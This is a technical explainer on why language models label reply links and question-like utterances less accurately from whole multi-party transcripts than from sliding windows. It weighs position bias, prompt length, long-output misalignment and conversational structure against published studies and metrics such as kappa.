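# Why language models do worse when given a whole multi-party transcript at once: the lost-in-the-middle effect and other explanations

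## What whole-transcript prompting is and why it might fail

In whole-transcript prompting, the user gives a large language model the entire transcript of a conversation in one prompt, along with instructions, and asks for all the answers in one reply. Researchers who study meetings, classrooms and group chats use it for discourse tasks, which involve identifying how the parts of a conversation relate or what they do, such as who answered whom or which remarks were questions. The usual alternative is a sliding window, in which the model receives a fixed number of consecutive remarks, say twenty, and labels only the last of them. The window then moves forward by one remark and the process repeats.

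Whole-transcript prompting often does worse than prompting with a window of the transcript, although it should have the advantage because a window leaves out everything before its first line. Ravi, David and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, asked OpenAI models to identify which earlier remark each remark in a group discussion was answering. GPT-4.1 got about 11% right when given whole transcripts and 66% when given windows of twenty remarks.

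### How long a transcript is for a model

The transcripts were short enough to fit in a language model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Tokens are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word splits into several, so English averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The discussions that Ravi and colleagues used average about 2,600 words, or about 3,500 tokens before adding speaker names, timestamps and instructions.

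A 3,500-token discussion would have been too long for many early models, which developers often trained with context windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Lost in the Middle*). But it takes up less than 3% of the 128,000 tokens accepted by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model tested in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Even a four- to five-hour session of a role-playing game would fit, at about 55,000 tokens in the transcripts collected for *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). This leaves the question of why accuracy falls even when a transcript is well within the limit.

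### Utterances, threads and reply links

An utterance is one stretch of talk by one speaker, and it is the unit that analysts number and label. A reply link is a label connecting an utterance to the earlier one it answers or continues. A thread is a set of utterances connected by reply links, possibly with other talk in between.

*Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) formally defines the task as finding the parent of each utterance in a chronological log, meaning the earlier utterance it replies to. These reply links fully determine the threads. In the graph terms used in *Disentangling Online Chats with DAG-Structured LSTMs* (2021), the threads are connected components, so two utterances belong to the same thread if a chain of reply links joins them.

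An invented example shows what this involves. Three teachers are planning a school trip.

| No. | Speaker | Utterance | Reply link | Thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara | What time does the coach leave on Friday? | none (new thread) | coach |
| 2 | Tom | Half past eight, from the side gate, but we still need | 1 | coach |
| 3 | Mara | Yeah. | 2 | coach |
| 4 | Tom | a second adult to sit at the back. | 2 | coach |
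| 5 | Idris | Has anybody counted the packed lunches? | none (new thread) | lunches |
| 6 | Mara | I can sit at the back. | 4 | coach |
| 7 | Tom | Twenty-six, two of them vegetarian. | 5 | lunches |
| 8 | Idris | Only two? My list has three. | 7 | lunches |

Mara's "Yeah" is a backchannel, a brief acknowledgement that adds nothing of substance. Under Ravi and colleagues' coding rules, a speaker who carries on after a backchannel is continuing the earlier line, so utterance 4 links to 2, not 3. Utterances 6 and 7 each link back past a line from the other thread. A rule that linked every utterance to the one just before it would get only four of the eight right: 1 (which has nothing before it), 2, 3 and 8.

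With whole-transcript prompting, the model writes all eight links in one reply, while with a sliding window it writes one link per call. Sliding windows were used before chat assistants existed. *Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversations with Dynamic Topic Tracking* (2020) describes a model trained to find the parent of the last utterance in each window as the window moves through a conversation with interleaved threads.

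### How a transformer processes a prompt

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. These networks take a sequence of tokens and compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, the program chooses a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes the steps inside the network.

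The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From the vector at position i it computes three more by multiplying with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, which represents the information sought at that position; a key kᵢ, against which other positions' queries are matched; and a value vᵢ, the content on offer. It then scores position j for position i:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of components in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores on a steady scale. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

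αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢᵣ), summing over every position r that i may use

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values, zᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In the teachers' exchange, a large weight from "back" in utterance 6 to "back" in utterance 4 would carry over the information that the group needed a second adult there.

Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, which tie. It gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens, but only 4% among 3,500. Trained networks can widen the gap in scores, so this arithmetic shows how a long prompt can dilute attention but doesn't predict what any given model will do. Models also have many chances to find the right token. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel (GPT-3 has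 96 per layer), and then a smaller network transforms each position separately. Later layers work on the output of earlier ones, so they compare vectors that already contain information from elsewhere in the text.

Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, because the causal mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. The vectors for utterance 2 therefore contain nothing from utterance 3 onwards, while every later position can use the first token of the prompt. In whole-transcript prompting, all the labels come after the final utterance, so to label utterance 12 of 197 the model has to use tokens more than 3,000 positions back. In a sliding window, the utterance to label comes at the end of the excerpt, close to where the label will go.

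The score formula doesn't depend on i and j themselves, so word order has to be handled separately. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows that shuffling the input to plain attention, with no mask and no positional information, shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Positional encoding adds the missing information about order. Absolute methods add a vector for "position 137" to the token at that position, while relative methods adjust the score according to the distance between two tokens. Rotary position embedding, which *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) calls the de facto standard for language models, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. When the network multiplies a query and a key, the absolute angles cancel and only the difference between the positions remains. Some pairs of components rotate fast and distinguish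 neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly and register long distances.

Li warns that attention under this scheme does not necessarily fade steadily with distance, because the individual components oscillate. Li also warns that a model that can compute positions for a long input may still not use that input reliably, which applies directly to transcripts.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and Cohen's kappa

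Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. The crude rule above, with four links right out of eight, scores 0.50.

Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the rest. If 30 of 100 utterances are questions, a model that never marks a question still has an accuracy of 0.70. Macro F1 makes this failure visible by scoring each label separately. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores with equal weight for every label, however rare. The model in this example gets 0 for questions and 0.82 for the rest, so its macro F1 is 0.41. Comparing studies requires checking which formula they used, because Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that the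 same name is also used for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two measures can differ by as much as 0.5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, which here is the same as accuracy. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model assigned its labels at random but kept their overall proportions. It is calculated by multiplying the model's share of each label by the true share and adding up the products. For the idle model, Pₑ is 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70 = 0.70, so kappa is exactly 0. If another model marks 30 utterances as questions, is right about 20 of them, and labels 60 of the 70 others correctly, its accuracy is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains kappa as a fraction of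 the agreement beyond chance that perfect raters would reach, and this model has achieved about half of it.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the score a lot. When GPT-4.1 used whole transcripts to mark the utterances that invite a response, Ravi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.68 but a kappa of 0.05. Accuracy and kappa are much closer for reply links, because the labels are spread over many line numbers and random matches are rare.

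### Four candidate causes

The lost-in-the-middle effect is the best-known explanation, and Ravi and colleagues suggest it as a likely factor. Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions most accurately when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and less accurately when it was in the middle. This is a position bias, a change in accuracy caused only by where information appears. If it explains why models do worse with whole transcripts, accuracy plotted against utterance number should form a U.

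However, a high start to the curve would be weak evidence of position bias. Utterance 5 has only four possible parents and utterance 150 has 149, so early links are easier even without position bias. The U's rise towards the end of the transcript would be stronger evidence.

Length alone could lower accuracy. Du and colleagues report that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as they lengthened prompts, even when the models could still recite all the relevant text. If length alone is the cause, accuracy should fall wherever the needed utterances appear in the transcript, including the beginning and end, and moving them should not restore it.

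The length of the answer may also cause errors. For a transcript of 197 utterances, the model must write 197 labels in one call, each on its own line with the right number and speaker. Each line it writes, including any mistakes, becomes part of the input for the next, and skipping one utterance can misalign all the later labels. If this is the main problem, accuracy should recover when the prompt keeps the full transcript but asks for only one label. Errors should also become more common towards the end of a long reply, whereas under the lost-in-the-middle effect, accuracy should improve there.

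Finally, group conversation may be hard to untangle. Ravi and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained researchers divided the same conversation into threads and agreed with one another between 15% and 87% of the time. Chang, Chen and Bamman (2023), in *Dramatic Conversation Disentanglement*, give an example from a television script in which a boy says "Hey" to two people, one of them answers "Good morning", and he then says "Talk to you later". His farewell doesn't answer the greeting and hardly starts a new topic, so the annotators linked it to his own "Hey" for lack of a better option. If this kind of structure causes the problem, models should make mistakes in short conversations too, and the mistakes should cluster at interruptions, resumed sentences and unannounced changes of topic.

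These causes can operate together. For example, a position bias might appear only once a prompt is long, and interleaved threads might do more harm when there are more of them to keep apart. A simple comparison between whole transcripts and windows cannot separate the causes, as the figures for an average discussion in Ravi and colleagues' corpus show.

| | Whole transcript | Window of 20 utterances |
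|---|---|---|
| Place of the utterance to label | anywhere from first to last | always last |
| Length of the conversation in the prompt | about 3,500 tokens | about 350 tokens |
| Labels per call | about 197 | 1 |
| Possible parents for an utterance | every earlier utterance | at most 19 |

Going from the left column to the right changes every row at once. Narrowing the choice of parents does almost no harm in this corpus, since linked utterances were never more than 13 turns apart, and it may well help by removing wrong answers. Position bias, a length effect or the burden of writing many labels could therefore each explain higher accuracy in windows. An experiment has to change one row and hold the others constant to distinguish between these explanations.

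## The thread-labelling study: the same conversations whole and in windows

Ravi and colleagues wanted to know whether labelling the threads of a group discussion would help a model with later analysis, such as finding the moments when one student draws another into the talk. To get thread labels cheaply, they tried several ways of prompting, and found that models did worse with whole transcripts than with windows. The study wasn't designed to explain this gap, but it offers the most direct evidence on the question because it tested the same models on the same conversations both ways.

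### The conversations and the human labels

The corpus has 12 transcripts, with 2,365 utterances and 31,535 words in total. In most, three high-school students analyse data in spreadsheets alongside an AI "peer" named Oscar. In the others, two adults and an AI agent named Red Morgan rank items to salvage from a sinking ship. Oscar's voice software was slow, so Oscar sometimes replied to something said several turns earlier, and the students sometimes ignored its remarks.

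Three researchers wrote the coding guidebook while labelling 575 utterances across four transcripts, discussing their disagreements after each round. Coders start from the utterance just before the current one and work backwards until they find one that the current utterance answers or extends. If two candidates are equally good, they take the nearer. If nothing fits, the utterance starts a new thread, and an utterance with two parts can get two labels. On the fourth transcript, of 200 utterances, the researchers reached a kappa of 0.89. This is a reasonable ceiling for the models, though the researchers had spent several rounds learning to agree. Two of them then divided the remaining transcripts between them.

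The links between utterances and their parents are short, with an average of 1.28 turns in between and a maximum of 13. Consecutive utterances count as zero turns apart, so the parent is typically two or three utterances earlier.

### Kappa on whole transcripts and in windows

In both conditions the model received the same kind of instructions, which gave it the role of an expert coder, defined a thread, described the backwards search and set out eight rules for awkward cases, with examples. Ravi and colleagues also tried giving the model whole transcripts along with one or three other fully labelled transcripts as worked examples.

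These are the kappas, averaged over conversations, for the seven OpenAI models.

| Model | Whole transcript | Whole, with three worked transcripts | Window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| o1-mini | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

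GPT-4.1's kappa differed by 0.55 between whole transcripts and windows. Its kappa in windows had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the 12 conversations, which gives a standard error of about 0.06, so chance can't account for a gap that large.

GPT-4o-mini, in the bottom row, gained almost nothing from windows (0.40 to 0.41), yet it beat every larger model on whole transcripts. It may have followed a crude rule in both conditions, such as linking most utterances to the line above. The model could apply such a rule without understanding the conversation, so a long transcript would hardly hurt its score, and the rule would often be right because the links are so short. This is a guess, since Ravi and colleagues don't report how well the rule would score on its own.

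The size of the window made little difference. GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.67 with 10 utterances, 0.65 with 20 and 0.67 with 30. A window of 10 is too short to include the most distant parents, but because the average gap is 1.28 turns, at most about one link in seven can reach outside it. This is the only comparison in the study that changes the amount of conversation while still asking for one label per call. But even 30 utterances are only about 400 words, so a length effect could still appear between 400 and 2,600 words.

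Ravi and colleagues count 1,325 utterances, 56% of the corpus, as linked to no thread, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. If they had scored all of these as "new thread", a program that wrote "new thread" on every line would have been right 56% of the time, five times as often as GPT-4.1 with whole transcripts. Such a common label would also push kappa well below accuracy, but for GPT-4.1 in windows the two are nearly equal, at 0.652 and 0.658. Ravi and colleagues probably left most of these utterances out of the scoring.

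Using windows costs more because each transcript takes about 197 calls rather than one, and every call repeats the instructions. The total was still less than a dollar per transcript, whereas an hour of talk takes a human coder an hour and a half to label, which costs about $25.

### Which links the model got wrong

One of the human coders sorted the links in three student transcripts by type. GPT-4.1's scores vary enormously between the types.

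| Type of link | What the utterance does | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel | acknowledges briefly ("yeah") | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Explicit connection | joins on with a word such as "because" or "but" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Adjacency pair | answers a question or an offer | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Implicit connection | follows on without any such word | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Consensus | sums up what the group has decided | 0.75 | 0.69 |
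| Self-continuation | resumes the speaker's own earlier remark | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Topic transition | moves the group to something new | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In the teachers' exchange, Tom's "a second adult to sit at the back" is a self-continuation, so the model has to look past Mara's "Yeah" to link it to his earlier line. Idris's question about the packed lunches is a topic transition, so the right answer is that no earlier line fits. Human coders also found topic transitions hard to define, because the students drifted between sub-topics and rarely announced a change.

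Some of the scores are based on very few utterances. On consensus statements, each of the seven models scored exactly 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, which suggests there were only four such utterances. The averages for self-continuation fit nine utterances in one transcript and eleven in another. The low score for self-continuation is still believable, because none of the seven models labelled much more than half of those utterances correctly.

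These scores almost certainly come from windows, because GPT-4.1 got only 11% of links right on whole transcripts. The errors therefore occur even when the prompt is short and the model writes a single label. They fit the fourth candidate cause, the tangled structure of group talk, and help explain why the model reaches only about 0.65 when trained people reach 0.89. They don't explain the much larger drop from 0.65 to 0.10. The same breakdown for whole transcripts would help explain that drop by showing whether the model gets even the easy "yeah" wrong there, but Ravi and colleagues don't give one.

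### Marking the utterances that invite a response

The second experiment used a coding scheme named ABCDE, after five moves in group talk: agreeing, building on an idea, chatting, differing and eliciting a response. The human coders applied the labels for agreeing (kappa 0.32) and building (0.49) too inconsistently for those labels to serve as a standard. They were most consistent on eliciting (0.88), so Ravi and colleagues restricted the experiment to that label. An utterance counts as "Elicit" if it asks for information, feedback or action, as in "What do you think?" About 29% of utterances fit this definition.

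GPT-4.1 marked these utterances under six conditions. It received either the whole transcript or windows of 10, and the text had no thread labels, labels from the human coders, or labels that GPT-4.1 had produced in the first experiment.

| Text given | Thread labels | Accuracy | Kappa | Marked "Elicit", per 100 utterances | Correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | none | 0.68 | 0.05 | 12 | 4 |
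| Whole | from the model | 0.85 | 0.63 | 27 | 21 |
| Whole | from humans | 0.85 | 0.62 | 26 | 20 |
| Window of 10 | none | 0.83 | 0.60 | 30 | 21 |
| Window of 10 | from the model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 27 | 21 |
| Window of 10 | from humans | 0.85 | 0.62 | 26 | 20 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. They follow from the published accuracy and F1 once one knows that 28.84% of utterances are "Elicit", and they reproduce the published kappas to within a hundredth. (The F1 has to be the score for "Elicit" alone. The published column heading is "macro", but with two labels an accuracy of 0.68 can't go with a macro F1 of 0.21.)

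GPT-4.1's accuracy of 67.6% in the first row is poor, because a program that never marked anything would score 71%. The model marked about 12 of every 100 utterances and was right about 4 of them, while marking 12 at random would get 3 or 4 right. Given a whole transcript, GPT-4.1 did roughly as well as guessing on this task, although the utterances it had to find are mostly plain questions that a reader can recognise from the sentence alone.

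Thread labels removed the loss, raising kappa on whole transcripts from 0.05 to 0.63, slightly above the result for plain windows. This is a rise of 0.58 on the kappa scale, to more than twelve times the starting value, though Ravi and colleagues call it a gain of 58%.

This is the most informative result in the study because it shows that several of the candidate causes are not enough, by themselves, to produce the failure. The model still had the entire conversation in its prompt, made longer by the labels. It still wrote about 197 lines in one reply, and the middle utterances were still in the middle.

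Recognising a question doesn't seem to depend much on knowing which thread it belongs to. The model's own thread labels helped as much as the human ones (0.63 and 0.62), even though about a third of the model's were wrong. If the model had been relying on the labels to learn who was answering whom, accurate labels should have helped more. In windows, where the model could also have used that information, thread labels added only 0.02 to 0.04, well within the variation between conversations. Neither result fits the explanation that the model struggled because the threads were mixed together and that the labels helped by separating them, which is close to how Ravi and colleagues interpret the study.

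The labels may have helped simply because each contains a line number. Numbers throughout the transcript could help a model keep track of which line it is on. Only the prompt for the labelled transcript tells the model that the text includes timestamps, speaker tags and utterance indices, and warns it about Oscar's delays. If the plain transcript also lacked line numbers, the model would have had to count utterances, and that alone might ruin the answers. The published prompts leave a blank where the transcript goes, so they don't show whether the plain version had line numbers.

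Both of these prompts also contain contradictory instructions, first to label only the final utterance and later to write exactly one line for every utterance. A model that sometimes followed the first instruction would leave most utterances unmarked, which could explain why there were 12 marks instead of 29. But the same wording caused no visible problem when thread labels were present.

Ravi and colleagues ran three more prompts as baselines, all adapted from other researchers' work and without thread labels. The one based on Martinenghi, Donabauer and colleagues (2024) used the whole transcript and reached a kappa of 0.10. The one based on Qamar, Tong and Huang (2025) used windows, asked only about the last utterance, and reached 0.50. The third, based on Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), also used windows but reached only 0.002, so the prompts with windows did not always do better than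 the one with the whole transcript.

That third baseline did badly even though its prompt was short. The prompt names a single target utterance, but it also includes an instruction to work out the addressee "for each utterance" and an answer format for each utterance, with a three-line example. The results work out at about 14 marks per 100 utterances, of which 4 were correct, which is almost exactly how the model failed on whole transcripts. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one confusingly worded prompt that differed from the others in several ways. But it shows that a model can do as badly on a window as on a whole transcript, and it suggests that the form of the reply may matter as well as the length of the prompt.

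### Whether the middle of the prompt is to blame

Ravi and colleagues name prompt length as one likely factor in the poor results. They cite earlier work for the claim that models underuse information in the middle of long prompts, and add that models have trouble following threads through very large contexts. Of the works they cite, only Liu and colleagues' experiments concern where information sits in the prompt.

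In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 13 artificial tasks, such as finding several planted numbers or listing the most common words in a long string. Nearly all the models got much worse as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. This is mainly a finding about length, and it is a poor match for these transcripts, which are at the very bottom of that range. A transcript of 3,500 tokens plus instructions is not much longer than 4,000 tokens, and Hsieh and colleagues chose their tasks partly because most models did decently on them at that length.

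The threads in *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) are chains of random 32-character strings, not conversations. Each string leads to the next, and the model has to report the last one. Most of the 17 models tested became less accurate as the text or the chain grew longer. When asked to look up just a single string, most models were less accurate towards the middle of long inputs, which supports the lost-in-the-middle effect. But GPT-4o, one of the models that fell to a kappa of 0.10 on whole transcripts, had a perfect score on this simpler test at every depth and length tested. Asking for up to 25 strings at once made little difference to the stronger models, though a transcript calls for about eight times as many answers.

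GPT-4.1 is a similar case. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, reports that GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions can retrieve a planted sentence from any position in up to a million tokens. It also cites the investment firm Carlyle as saying that GPT-4.1 overcame lost-in-the-middle errors. Vendors' testimonials deserve some suspicion, and finding a planted sentence is much easier than deciding which of several remarks somebody is answering. Still, a model that can find a sentence anywhere in a million tokens is unlikely to overlook line 100 of a 3,500-line transcript.

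The ranking of the models is even harder to explain by a weakness at handling long text. In the Graphwalks test, the prompt is filled with a network of linked codes, and the model must trace connections through it. Like labelling reply links, this requires relating items in different places. OpenAI published scores for the version where the model must list all the codes a given number of steps away. In prompts under 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both scored 61.7%, o3-mini 51.0%, GPT-4o 41.7%, GPT-4o-mini 29.0% and GPT-4.1-nano 25.0%. Yet GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were the two best models on whole transcripts. If labelling whole transcripts mainly tested how well a model uses a long prompt, the ranking on whole transcripts should have been roughly the reverse.

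Adding the three worked transcripts also tests the length explanation, because they lengthen the prompt from about 3,500 tokens to more than 14,000, not counting instructions. If length were the problem, kappa should have fallen for every model. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.28, much more than chance variation would produce. GPT-4.1's rose to 0.16, which could easily be noise. Kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.02 for GPT-4.1-nano and from 0.11 to 0.05 for o1-mini, so the extra length may have hurt those two. For GPT-4o, at least, the benefit of the examples outweighed any harm from the length.

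The lost-in-the-middle effect could explain why GPT-4o improved when given examples. They come before the new transcript, which ends up in the last quarter of the prompt, and models tend to use the end of a prompt well. That explanation doesn't work for the thread labels, which are attached to the utterances and don't move them. If the model couldn't use line 100 because of its position, it should have had the same trouble with the label on that line. A label might make a line easier to pick out, so that attention finds it despite its position. But then position does harm only when there is little to distinguish the line, which is a narrower claim than the one Ravi and colleagues cite.

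The size of the loss also bears on the lost-in-the-middle explanation. Suppose that GPT-4.1 labelled the beginning and end of each transcript as well as it did in windows, 66% correct, and got everything in between wrong. For the average to fall to 11%, the beginning and end together would have to make up only about a sixth of the transcript, or 32 utterances out of 197, and the "middle" would have to be the other five-sixths.

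A plot of accuracy against utterance number would settle much of this, but Ravi and colleagues publish no such plot or table. Their appendix breaks the errors down by model and type of link, but not by position in the transcript.

The conditions also differed in a way not listed in the previous section's table. When GPT-4.1 labelled reply links in windows, the prompt showed the links already assigned to the other utterances in the window. Ravi and colleagues describe these as the threading decisions "made so far", which suggests the model's own output, but they never state whether the labels came from the model or from the human coders. Human labels would amount to nineteen correct worked examples from the same conversation, and part of the gain from 0.10 to 0.65 would then be due to the coders' work. In the "Elicit" experiment, however, the plain windows carried no earlier labels and kappa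 still rose from 0.05 to 0.60, which is some evidence that windows help without them.

### Right labels on the wrong lines

The pattern of results also raises the possibility that the model judges many utterances correctly but attaches its labels to the wrong lines. Ravi and colleagues don't discuss this.

Suppose a model works out all eight links in the teachers' exchange correctly but skips the line for utterance 3, Mara's "Yeah". The label for utterance 4 then lands on line 3, the label for utterance 5 lands on line 4, and so on, leaving line 8 empty. Lines 1 and 2 are right, and line 3 is right by luck, because utterances 3 and 4 both answer utterance 2. The other five lines are wrong, so the model scores three out of eight even though it worked out every link correctly. In a transcript of 197 utterances, a slip after about 32 lines would be enough to lower the score from 66% to 11%.

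This account would explain several of the findings. Thread labels would help by giving the model line numbers to refer to, and wrong links would provide these as well as right ones. Worked transcripts would help by showing what a complete list of labels looks like. Windows would solve the problem because a model that writes only one label is very unlikely to put it in the wrong place.

There is some evidence that models lose their place in this way, though on a different kind of task. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked models to copy texts made of unrelated words while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A line-by-line comparison of GPT-4o mini's answers with the correct text showed many apparent errors. Kutomanov then aligned the answers by content, so that a skipped or repeated line no longer misaligned everything after it.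 At most 16% of the apparent errors were wrong replacements in the right place. In the rest, the model had lost its place or the line-by-line comparison had mismatched the texts. Where the model kept its place, it broke a rule only 5% of the time.

The comparison has limits. GPT-4o mini's place-keeping fell to half only at about 13,500 words of output, and GPT-4.1 mini's at about 53,600, and both figures are extrapolated beyond the lengths measured. A list of 197 reply links is perhaps a thousand words long, and the number and speaker's name required on every line ought to make it easier to keep one's place. However, a single early slip would spoil a labelled transcript, and that is a far smaller failure than having half the words out of place. The models' order is also the reverse of what the copying results would predict. GPT-4o mini loses its place sooner than GPT-4.1 mini when copying,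 but it did much better with whole transcripts, scoring 0.40 against 0.08.

The "Elicit" counts are another result that slipped labels don't explain well. A model whose labels slide down a line or two should still mark about the right number of utterances, though in the wrong places. GPT-4.1 marked 12 per 100 when the true figure was 29, so either it also left out many lines or it failed to recognise the questions. Its reply-link scores are also strangely uniform, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across conversations. Slips at random points would spread the scores out more. A constant error, such as numbering every line one too low from the start, would fit better.

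Misalignment is still a hypothesis, with indirect support and some evidence against it. It would be easy to test on existing replies by shifting the model's labels up or down by a line or two and seeing whether agreement with the human coders rises sharply. An even simpler check needs no human labels. Each line of the reply has to give the speaker's name as well as the utterance number, so if the labels have slipped, the names will stop matching the transcript where the slip happened.

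## Experiments that move the relevant passage within the prompt

Experiments on question answering can isolate the effect of position, which comparing whole transcripts with windows can't. The experimenter gives the model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer, and repeats the test with that document in a different place each time. The question, the other documents and the length stay the same. Doing this for hundreds of questions gives an accuracy for each place, and any difference between places comes from either position or chance.

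### The U-shaped curve in 2023

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, annotators had found a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. The researchers put this paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained the answer.

No passage was longer than 100 tokens, so 30 of them make a prompt of about 3,000 tokens. The transcripts in the thread-labelling study are slightly longer on average, so they are long enough for a lost-in-the-middle effect, at least in models of that generation.

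The experiment also measured two baselines for GPT-3.5-Turbo, then OpenAI's standard chat model. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the paragraph with the answer, and 56.1% when given no documents, so that it had to rely on memory. With 20 or 30 passages, it did best when the answer came first or last. When the answer was in between, accuracy could drop by more than 20 points, to below the score with no documents.

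Part of that shortfall may come from the prompt's instruction to use only the search results. A model that follows this instruction but misses the right passage has to answer from a distractor, whereas a model given no documents can answer from memory.

The curve kept its shape when Liu and colleagues put the distractors in random order, and it also appeared in models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Versions of models with longer context windows did almost exactly as well as the originals on prompts that fit in both windows.

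A second task did not require understanding the text. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. Given one identifier, the model had to return the other in its pair. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, so even in 2023 some models could look up an item anywhere in a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle. Stating the question both before and after the data made the other models almost perfect at this task too, but it barely changed how accuracy varied with position on the Wikipedia questions.

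### The same test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The largest include OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4, which has 1.6 trillion. Each prompt had 20 documents, with the answer in the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The test had 500 questions in each of four languages.

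They measured position bias as the gap between the best and worst place:

Δ = max e(k) − min e(k)

Here e(k) is the percentage of questions the model answers exactly right when the answer document is in place k. If a model scores 80, 78, 77, 78 and 79 in the five places, its gap is 3 points. These are the gaps without any reasoning mode.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
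| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues report a "distinct" U shape in most models, which generally do better when the relevant passage is first or last than when it is in the middle. But the U has become very shallow. GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500.

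Even that may overstate the bias. The gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. Suppose that 8% of a model's answers changed at random between any two orderings of the documents, and that no position was better than any other. With 500 questions, the gap would average about 2 points. The published gaps have no error bars, so it is unclear how much of a gap of 2.1 or 2.3 is position bias. The gaps for Qwen3-1.7B are too large to explain this way.

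Not all of the improvement since 2023 should be credited to better models, because the new test has easier distractors. Liu and colleagues used the passages most relevant to the question as distractors, whereas the 2026 test draws its 19 at random from the same dataset. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which also places the answer at evenly spaced points, uses retrieved distractors rather than random ones because they make the task harder. The Qwen3-1.7B result gives some reason to suspect that the 2026 test is easier, since the model is tiny but its gap in English is only about a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

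*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) still finds the familiar U-shaped accuracy curve in recent models, namely Qwen3 at three sizes. Its method strengthens a model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt. Applying it to the 5th to 25th passages raised accuracy there so much that the U turned upside down. This is good evidence that these models could use the middle passages but gave them too little attention.

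A flat accuracy curve can also hide a small bias, because accuracy depends only on the answer the model gives. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far contradictory information in a prompt shifts the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Information at the start or end shifted these probabilities more than information in the middle, but the answers showed no such pattern. Somebody labelling a transcript can ignore a bias this small unless many of the decisions are close.

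### What reasoning fixes

Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out many intermediate steps before answering. When Li and colleagues turned this mode on for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the models' curves became nearly flat.

To find out why, they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 one point for each of the five positions of the relevant passage at which it answered a question correctly, with and without reasoning. The model scored higher with reasoning on 65 questions. In 38.4% of these, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. In 27.7%, it had cited some documents but not the most relevant one. The remaining 33.9% had no visible explanation.

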